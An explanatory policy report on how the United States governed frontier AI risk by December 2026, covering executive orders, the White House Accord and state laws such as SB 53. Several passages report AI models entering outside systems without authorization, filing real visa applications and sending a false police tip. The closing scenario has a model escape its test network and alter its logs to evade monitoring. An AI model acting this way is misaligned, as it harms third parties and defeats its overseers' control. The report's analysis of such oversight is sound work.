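# Governing high-risk AI in the United States: risk assessment and mitigation duties as a first step

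## What does it mean to govern high-risk AI at home?

Domestic AI governance is the body of laws, agency rules and voluntary commitments through which a country controls how companies build and use AI within its borders. Much of the debate in the United States is about whether developers must look for a powerful system's dangers, reduce them, and show someone outside the company that they have done so, before the system does serious damage. California and New York enacted laws on this in 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's briefing for members of Congress, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), federal policy has relied on voluntary testing, partnerships with companies and the powers agencies already hold.

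### Two kinds of high risk

American lawmakers attach labels such as "high-risk" and "high-impact" to two different things. One is a use of AI. Under federal agencies' rules, a use is high-impact when an AI system's output serves as a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's rights, safety, or access to things like housing, credit and employment. The system's size is irrelevant, so a simple program that ranks job applicants can qualify, while a very capable chatbot that tidies up office memos does not. The Biden and Trump administrations both accepted this approach for the government's own AI. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces how the White House budget office under each president set minimum risk practices that agencies must have in place before they use AI.

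The other is a model, the trained core of an AI system that turns a request into an output. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, and the worry is what it could do in the wrong hands or outside anyone's control, whatever its developer intended. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the AGORA archive's copy of the state's frontier AI law, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

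These two kinds of risk need different tools. A regulator can count a hiring program's errors across thousands of applicants, and a rejected applicant can ask a person to review the decision. Catastrophes are too rare and too destructive to learn from that way, so most of the work to manage that risk has to happen before any harm occurs.

### Compute, weights and the company's own use

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which models count as frontier models. Training compute is the total number of elementary arithmetic operations that computers perform as they repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the training data. California sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would take a little over three years to reach it. The count includes later fine-tuning,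 which is further training of an existing model, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

Using compute as the measure has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to check the figure, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested. A compute threshold also exempts most of the industry, because only a few companies can carry out training runs of that size (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2025).

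Compute is a crude measure of danger, though. Better training methods produce the same ability with less computation, and developers can make up for less training by letting a model reason for longer or try many answers when it is used. *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates this with a capability that would take 10^26 training operations but needs only 10^24, a hundredth of California's threshold, when the system does more computation in use. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute works best as an easy first filter, to find developers who may deserve a closer look. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead defines the frontier by performance, counting systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Performance is closer to what matters, but nobody can measure it until the model exists, and developers need to know what duties apply during training.

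Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Stealing the weights therefore bypasses most other safeguards, and a developer cannot recall weights it has published.

California's law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but developers also use models inside their own companies, sometimes long before customers see them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that the same underlying model can pose more risk inside the company than outside it, because companies often run internal versions that comply with any request and may let them write code or launch training runs. Customers, researchers and journalists, who might notice trouble in a public product,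 can't see this internal use. California does require large developers to review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper note that the statute doesn't define the word.

### The risk-management cycle

The duties follow a common sequence, whatever their legal form: identify a hazard, estimate its likelihood and severity, compare the result with a threshold, mitigate, verify that the mitigation works, report, and decide whether to go ahead. SB 53 lists the required contents of a developer's published framework in nearly the same order. To see what each step involves, suppose that a new model may help a novice attack computer networks.

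The developer first writes down who could do what harm, and how. In this example, an untrained person uses the model to break into a hospital's systems. A developer who looked only for the hazards listed in California's SB 53 could miss this one, because the statute counts a cyberattack towards catastrophic risk only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A novice who steers the model through each step may therefore fall outside the definition. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill still before Congress, would add help with a "cyber weapon" to the list.

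The developer next estimates likelihood and severity. The relevant quantity is uplift, meaning how much more the novice can do with the model than with other available tools. Suppose a thousand novices attempt an attack each year, and one in a hundred succeeds with existing tools, compared with five in a hundred with the model. The model then adds 40 successful attacks a year, raising the total from 10 to 50. If each causes $30 million in damage, the added damage is $1.2 billion a year, but each attack is still far below California's $1 billion threshold, because the law counts damage separately for each incident. The developer therefore has to estimate both the total damage and how bad the worst attack could be.

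The developer then compares the finding with a risk threshold, the level at which it must apply specified safeguards or halt. The threshold might be the point at which a novice can complete an attack that normally takes a professional. Setting it in advance matters because a company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to be lenient.

If the model crosses the threshold, the developer mitigates the risk, perhaps by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring accounts for signs of an attack, or reserving the strongest capabilities for vetted defenders. Suppose these measures turn away 900 of 1,000 novices, who go back to their old tools. If 9 of those 900 succeed, along with 5 of the 100 who get through, the total is 14, only 4 more than without the model.

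That reassuring figure depends on the safeguards working as claimed, and testers check this by trying to get past them. If the safeguards stop only half the novices, there are 30 successful attacks in total. The model has added 20 of those, five times as many as it would have added if the safeguards had worked as claimed.

The developer reports the findings to the public or to an agency, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Then someone decides whether to release the model widely, offer it to a restricted group or hold it back, and separately whether staff may keep using it. The cycle starts again when the developer changes the model or attackers find a way around the safeguards.

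### Four strengths of rule

Governments can require this sequence to very different degrees, and the weakest approach is a voluntary promise. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a framework in which developers may give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. The developer in the example could decline to take part without breaking any law, and the Congressional Research Service lists refusal by major developers as a possible gap in the order's framework.

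A duty to disclose requires the developer to publish how it assesses and reduces risk, but lets the developer decide what those measures are. Staff of the California Assembly described an earlier draft of SB 53 as requiring companies to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, without prescribing particular standards. The enacted law goes somewhat further. Large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish and must not make materially false statements about them. A company that promised to restrict the network-attack model and then sold it to everyone would be in breach, but it would face much less legal risk if its framework had set a lax threshold in the first place.

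When developers have a duty to reach a standard, they no longer make the final decision on how much mitigation is enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed outside bodies would judge the largest developers against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the act defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Whether a company had met its obligations could then depend on whether its safeguards stop nine novices in ten or half of them.

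The strongest form of governance is permission before release, which keeps a model off the market until an authority approves it. Executive Order 14409 expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Some proposals would impose restrictions even earlier, at the training stage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* sets out a system in which only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier models. In practice, requiring permission differs most from requiring disclosure when the evidence is unclear, because a disclosure rule lets developers release a model while experts are still arguing, and a permission rule makes them wait.

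### Why start with assessment and mitigation?

The case for beginning with these duties is largely that developers know more about their models than legislators do. Developers have the test results, the usage data and the unreleased models, and legislators see what companies choose to show them. Bommasani and colleagues compare this to the oil industry, where ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with considerable accuracy while the company stressed uncertainty in public. A legislature that cannot yet define a safe model can still require developers to investigate the risks and share what they find. Voluntary reporting has been uneven, and when California's legislature passed SB 53, it found that some developers' reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient to protect the public.

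Lawmakers can also build on such duties later. *What is California's AI safety law*, from Brookings, describes the state's approach as starting with structured transparency and gathering evidence for future regulation. SB 53 makes modest provision for this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, beginning by January 2027, whether to update the definitions that determine who is covered.

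There is also an engineering argument for management-based regulation, in which firms must run a process for finding and controlling their own risks. Coglianese and Crum (2025), who favour this approach in *Leashes, not guardrails*, think fixed rules suit AI badly because the technology is, as the Society for Risk Analysis (2025) puts it in *The Future of AI Regulation*, too heterogeneous. A duty to reduce the uplift a model gives novices lets the developer choose between filters, monitoring and restricted access, and change the mix when attackers adapt.

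Critics make two main objections. The first is that the duties may turn into paperwork. Self-assessment is attractive because outsiders lack information, but that also makes it hard for them to check the results. A company that sets its own thresholds, runs its own tests and summarizes its own results can satisfy a disclosure law without changing anything, which some scholars call "transparency washing". Bommasani and colleagues take this objection seriously, but reply that publication lets journalists and researchers apply pressure, and that governments should plan in advance how they will use what they learn. Elsewhere, they call for independent verification. The best evidence against the objection would be cases in which an assessment led a developer to delay, restrict or abandon a model it would otherwise have released.

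The other objection is that a first step can delay stronger rules by using up the political will for them. Bommasani and colleagues warn that early policy choices tend to become hard to change, which is in tension with the promise to tighten the rules later. They give the example of the modern seat belt, which Volvo introduced in 1959. The federal government required belts in new cars only in 1968, and they doubt that AI will allow so much time. Some members of Congress want to restrict development first. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to guard against the risks, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Defenders of assessment duties can answer that fact-finding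 took up much of the time before the seat-belt requirement and that compulsory assessment should shorten that stage, though this helps only if someone has the power to act on the facts.

### Who can act

Congress has the broadest power. It can impose binding duties nationwide, create a licensing agency, and decide whether federal law displaces state law. Democrats won majorities in the November 2026 elections, but a Republican president can veto what they pass, and Crowell & Moring calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain. The President can direct agencies and negotiate with companies, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration went further in one case, requiring the developer Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. But executive orders are easy to undo. President Biden's, which required reports on models trained with more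 than 10^26 operations, lasted from October 2023 to January 2025. Within the Commerce Department, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops technical standards and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue unfair or deceptive business practices, which could include false claims about a model's safety. States can regulate companies that do business within their borders unless Congress preempts them, and California and New York have already done so for frontier developers.

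## What does the federal government require today?

No federal law requires a frontier developer to assess catastrophic risk, reduce it, report a serious incident or show a new model to the government before release. As of December 2026, federal policy on frontier models consists of presidential orders that bind agencies, promises by six companies, and older, general laws against hacking, fraud and deceptive business practices. The government previously imposed a reporting duty on developers for a little over a year, and much of the current debate is about whether to restore a similar one.

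### From promises to a reporting duty and back

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) describes them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Some of the commitments called for outsiders to oversee the companies' systems, but Fortune (2023) noted that they did not specify who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account. More companies signed up that September. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) is quite specific on some points, for example that a watermark on AI-generated audio or video should identify the model or service that made it but need not identify the user.

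President Biden turned part of this into an obligation on 30 October 2023. His Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President demand information from industries important to national defense. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to bring out dangerous behavior. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. This duty was only to report, so a developer could still release a model that had done badly in its tests.

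In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes another order that month, in which Trump told senior officials to end Biden's other measures to regulate advanced models.

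CAISI, the government's AI testing body, tests what companies agree to submit and has no power to hold back a release. The Biden administration set it up inside NIST as the AI Safety Institute, and it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, those agreements did not provide for public reporting of test results or cover every frontier developer. In June 2025 the Commerce Department gave the institute its current name and made it the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks.

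CAISI is also small. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. The administration has renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the news agency that the center's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the President might bring the center more prominence and money.

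### Executive Order 14409

When the administration returned to frontier models in June 2026, its main concern was hacking. Executive Order 14409 is dated 2 June, and the Federal Register published it on 5 June. Much of the order is addressed to agencies, which must strengthen their own networks and set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

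Section 3, which covers developers, requires agencies to build a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The definition doesn't depend on training compute, so a model trained with far less than 10^26 operations could be covered if it is good at breaking into computers. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered if it is mediocre at hacking. Because the test is classified, developers find out whether a model is covered by asking the government.

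Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its early, restricted release to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no further review period between that release and a public launch, and it attaches no consequence to a bad result. Within the risk-management cycle, the government helps to assess one hazard, while the developer still decides on mitigation and release. The order disclaims mandatory licensing for both the development and release of models.

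An earlier version of the order would have asked for 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final text. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also welcomed it, but told Newsday that the administration was belatedly redoing "something it hastily dismantled in its first year".

Warner's comparison is only partly right. Biden's order required developers to report on every model above a compute threshold, regardless of its capabilities, while Trump's order invites them to share models with one dangerous capability. However, officials who receive a model can test it themselves, whereas under Biden's order they received the developer's account of its own tests.

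According to the Congressional Research Service, the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, 30 days may be too little time to find the risks, and federal systems that hold sensitive details of many models will attract attackers. TechTarget (2026) questions whether review will stay voluntary in practice for companies that sell to federal agencies. A company bidding for a government contract may not feel free to refuse.

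Outsiders cannot easily judge any of this because the administration kept the details private. A White House official told Semafor that agencies had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish the text. If it did not, companies outside the briefings would have to decide whether to join a scheme they had not read. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to release the text. The signatories argued that Congress needs to see the framework while writing its own rules, and that the public should be able to oversee how the government reviews models.

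### The White House Accord

During the summer of 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments and entered other organizations' systems. On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

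1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working.
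4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from these teams and auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination among developers to slow the pace of AI. The Accord describes legislation only as something that may make sense "over time".

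Executive Order 14409 opens with the belief behind the administration's case for self-policing, that overly burdensome regulation would stifle the innovation behind the country's lead in AI. A December 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025) applies the same reasoning to the states, directing the Commerce Secretary to identify their "onerous" AI laws. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson argues that large developers can use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep smaller rivals out, creating a regulatory "moat". Supporters can also point out that self-policing has moved faster. The signatories took on external audits within weeks of the summer's incidents, while the Commerce Department had not finished its reporting rule almost 15 months after Biden's order.

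Trump calls the Accord "morally binding", and it has no other means of enforcement. The law firm Baker Botts reports in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that some commentators have questioned how strict and clear the controls are, and that the Accord does not appear to cover the rest of the industry. The Associated Press adds that the administration has not explained how it will monitor whether the six companies keep their promises. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the AP that letting developers police their own models, with no clear role for government testing, weakens independent checks.

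The vagueness matters most for the external auditor, who assesses whether a company's controls are working. The company designs those controls, and none of the four layers sets a level of risk at which the company must add safeguards or stop. For example, the developer of the earlier model that helps novices attack computer networks might build a filter meant to stop half of those novices. If the filter does so, an auditor could truthfully report that the control works, even though the model would still be adding 20 successful attacks a year.

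### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. A few days earlier, he had ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the task force with Ferguson, the Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, also head a working group on the Accord.

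The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October and has 120 days to report to the President. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from the charter, which puts the deadline at 12 February 2027. Counting from the announcement would make it 1 February. The members also commissioned a study from the President's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". According to the White House, they did not discuss new laws or rules.

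The Force has come closest to demanding something of developers on incident reporting. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website between May and August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model's task was to fill out a practice form, and that it looked for the real one when the practice version failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. The Force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". At the October meeting they assigned Michael to design a reporting system.

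The next day NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The guidance introduces the term "control incident" for an agent's significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator put in place, even if no outsider is harmed. The term excludes actions an agent takes mainly because an attacker has tricked it, since ordinary cybersecurity already covers that kind of failure. The guidance recommends that developers keep tamper-resistant logs, look for root causes, strengthen their controls before restarting a system, and share both incidents and near-misses with the three agencies.

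Clayton has since gone further in public, saying on 17 October that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk (2026) reported that the Force was considering mandatory reporting, but the Force has not announced such a rule or the legal basis for one. Biden's order shows that the Defense Production Act is one possible legal basis, and Congress could also create a duty directly.

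A reporting duty would face at least two difficulties. First, developers cannot report incidents they have not noticed. In another case that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company detected it only in late September. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would not shorten that delay. Second, developers may be reluctant to report candidly. A frank account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, helps prevent the next incident, but Hoefer points out that it could help a regulator or plaintiff just as much. Developers may be especially wary because Ferguson helps lead the body that wants their reports and also chairs the agency that is investigating several of them.

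### The deadlines of December and January

On 3 December, members of the Force met the six companies and agreed on dates for parts of the Accord. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it owns. According to the White House statement carried by CNA (2026), each company has until 31 December 2026 to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting in place controls that monitor its models' alignment and keep the models from entering systems unexpectedly. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

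These dates make the Accord somewhat easier to check. By January it should be possible to establish whether a company has hired an auditor, although only the process for controls comes with a commitment to announce anything. Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so they may start without a settled text to audit against, or end up helping to write one. The companies will also set those standards internally, so there could be six different minimums. Even with deadlines, the Accord is still "nonbinding", according to Semafor's report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

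### What existing law can reach

Trump and Ferguson both argue that the government does not need new rules because it will strictly enforce the existing ones. The main test of that approach so far is the FTC's investigation of several leading AI companies, which followed a series of breaches by AI agents. In the best-known breach, in July, many agents accessed Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without authorization. Baker Botts expects the commission to demand documents and testimony from executives as it looks for unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers.

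A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. The ban on deception gives voluntary promises some legal weight. If a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its models, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive even though no law required the audit. But this gives the FTC more grounds to act against a company that makes detailed safety claims than against one that makes none. Its usual remedy for a first violation is also fairly mild. It orders the company to stop, and the company faces fines if it breaks the order.

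Criminal law is harder to apply to these cases. Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which clearly covers a criminal who uses an agent to hack a bank. But the main federal hacking statute punishes people who gain access knowingly or intentionally. When an agent leaves a test environment without instructions and enters someone else's system, prosecutors may struggle to show that anyone at the developer intended it. Clayton says that "if your product does that, you are responsible". The Force must determine whether existing liability law supports him.

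Private plaintiffs, state attorneys general and the Securities and Exchange Commission are also taking action over alleged harms from AI, according to Crowell & Moring. Nearly all of these powers apply only after an injury or a misleading claim. The threat of an expensive lawsuit can make developers more careful, but none of these powers requires a company to look for catastrophic risks before it releases a model.

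| Status in December 2026 | Measure | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Executive Order 14409: classified cyber benchmark, voluntary review framework, stronger federal networks | Federal agencies |
| Binding | Minimum risk practices for the government's own high-impact AI | Federal agencies |
| Binding | Existing law on hacking, fraud, and unfair or deceptive practices | Everyone, including developers |
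| Optional | Government access to covered frontier models for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Developers that choose to take part |
| Promised | Internal team, external auditor and announced process for controls by 31 December 2026 | The Accord's six signatories |
| Promised | Minimum internal standards, and if possible a board committee meeting, by 31 January 2027 | The Accord's six signatories |
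| Planned | Incident-reporting system, which may become mandatory | Super Intelligence Force |
| Planned | Report to the President by February 2027 | Super Intelligence Force |

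## What do state laws already require of frontier developers?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that place duties on frontier developers that federal law does not. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315, formally the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, take effect on 1 January 2027. The three statutes share most of their wording, and the FRONTIER Act in Congress borrows SB 53's definitions. Colorado's AI law instead covers high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring.

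### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) classifies developers by computing power and revenue. Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. That total includes the revenue of companies that control it or that it controls, so a small laboratory inside a very big corporation counts as large.

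A start-up with a very large model but little revenue has lighter duties under SB 53. When it releases the model, it must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the act's fines apply only to large developers, so a start-up would not be fined under it for failing to report a critical safety incident.

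Large developers must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework covering ten topics. Besides thresholds and mitigation, these include the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside evaluators, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic, which leaves nearly all of the content up to the company. For example, a developer could arguably satisfy the item on outside evaluators by explaining that it rarely uses them. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

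A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else the company did to follow its framework. A system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a model, meets the requirement if it contains this information. Because the report can be published at the same time as the model, outside experts may have no chance to object before release. The company may also redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, as long as it explains the redactions where possible and keeps the full text for five years.

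Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They send these every three months by default, but can choose another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the office in writing. The summaries are confidential.

SB 53 also protects employees who warn the authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. The protection covers only employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who writes training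 software and discovers a danger may not be covered, although California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations.

Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

### What New York and Illinois add

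New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 and later rewrote it to follow California's law more closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* identifies the amending bill as S8828, and *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is the State Assembly's version.

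New York's law is somewhat more demanding than California's. A company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic in its framework, and it needs the state's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries. It must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can write rules requiring further reporting or publication. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's act exempts universities, has no whistleblower provisions like California's, and applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York.

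Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the New York office, naming their major owners and contact people, before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They pay a share of the office's costs, and a company that does not file can owe $1,000 a day. The filing requirement resembles a license, but the act does not authorize the office to reject a filing because the model is dangerous.

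Illinois copied the disclosure statement, the 72-hour deadline and the higher fines, and its whistleblower protections are much like California's. Its main addition is a compulsory audit. Illinois became the first state to require one when Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The state's requirement for a framework also starts only in 2028, though large developers will already have one because California requires it.

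The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can require auditors to read them on its premises and take no notes. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The act sets no deadline for completing the audit, so the first results may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

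### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, California passed two laws about the people who do this kind of checking. The first, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). In California, an IVO is an AI auditor that the state recognizes as expert in assessing AI risks. The FRONTIER Act uses the same name for bodies that would judge whether a developer's mitigation is adequate, but SB 813 gives its IVOs no such authority and expressly does not require anyone to hire one.

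The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers, and they must meet independence standards, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). For example, they cannot negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it.

Neither of California's new AI laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit, despite the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. In that article, AB 1405's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework." SB 813 does offer a modest incentive for audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though it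 does not settle the case.

| Law | Threshold | Main duty | Deadline | Outside verifier | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Follow a published framework, report on each release, report incidents | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if they put life at imminent risk | None required | $1 million per violation |
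| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same, for models with a link to New York | Same, plus a disclosure statement | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 if they put life at imminent risk | None required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as New York, plus an annual audit from 2028 | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 if they put life at imminent risk | Independent auditor that the developer hires | $1 million, then $3 million |
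| California SB 813 | No compute threshold | State sets criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | An IVO, if a developer chooses to hire one | None for developers |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors who conduct covered audits | Register and stay independent | 1 January 2029 | Registered auditor | Removal from the registry and referral for enforcement |

### When a model escapes its test environment

Suppose that in March 2027 a large developer is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased frontier model on an isolated network. On 1 March the model exploits a flaw, gets onto the internet and enters another company's server. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to $2 million. Engineers notice strange traffic on 10 March. At noon on 12 March they discover that the model altered its activity logs, which hid the escape from the developer's monitoring.

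California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same four ways, and most of the definition does not fit these facts. Unauthorized access to model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" also counts, but probably only above the catastrophic-risk thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

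The remaining category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The altered logs plausibly fit, but the deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The developer designed this test to elicit hacking, and it might argue that asking the model to defeat security includes asking it to defeat monitoring. The behavior must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which none of the statutes defines. The developer is the first to judge whether both conditions are met, and it may well prefer a conclusion that doesn't require it to file a report.

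If the developer concludes that the escape qualifies, its duties are as follows:

- **California (SB 53):** report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. Counting from the discovery of the altered logs, that is 27 March. The state could argue that the clock started with the strange traffic on 10 March, which would make it 25 March.
- **New York (RAISE Act):** report to the office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so by noon on 15 March. An unreleased model that the company built and tested entirely in California may be outside the act altogether.
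- **Illinois (SB 315):** report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, also by noon on 15 March.
- **California (SB 813 and AB 1405):** nothing to report, since neither law deals with incidents.

No state counts its reporting deadline from 1 March, when the escape happened. If the model had escaped through a gap in the network without tampering with its logs, the developer would probably not have to report it anywhere, though the voluntary federal guidance on "control incidents" would cover it.

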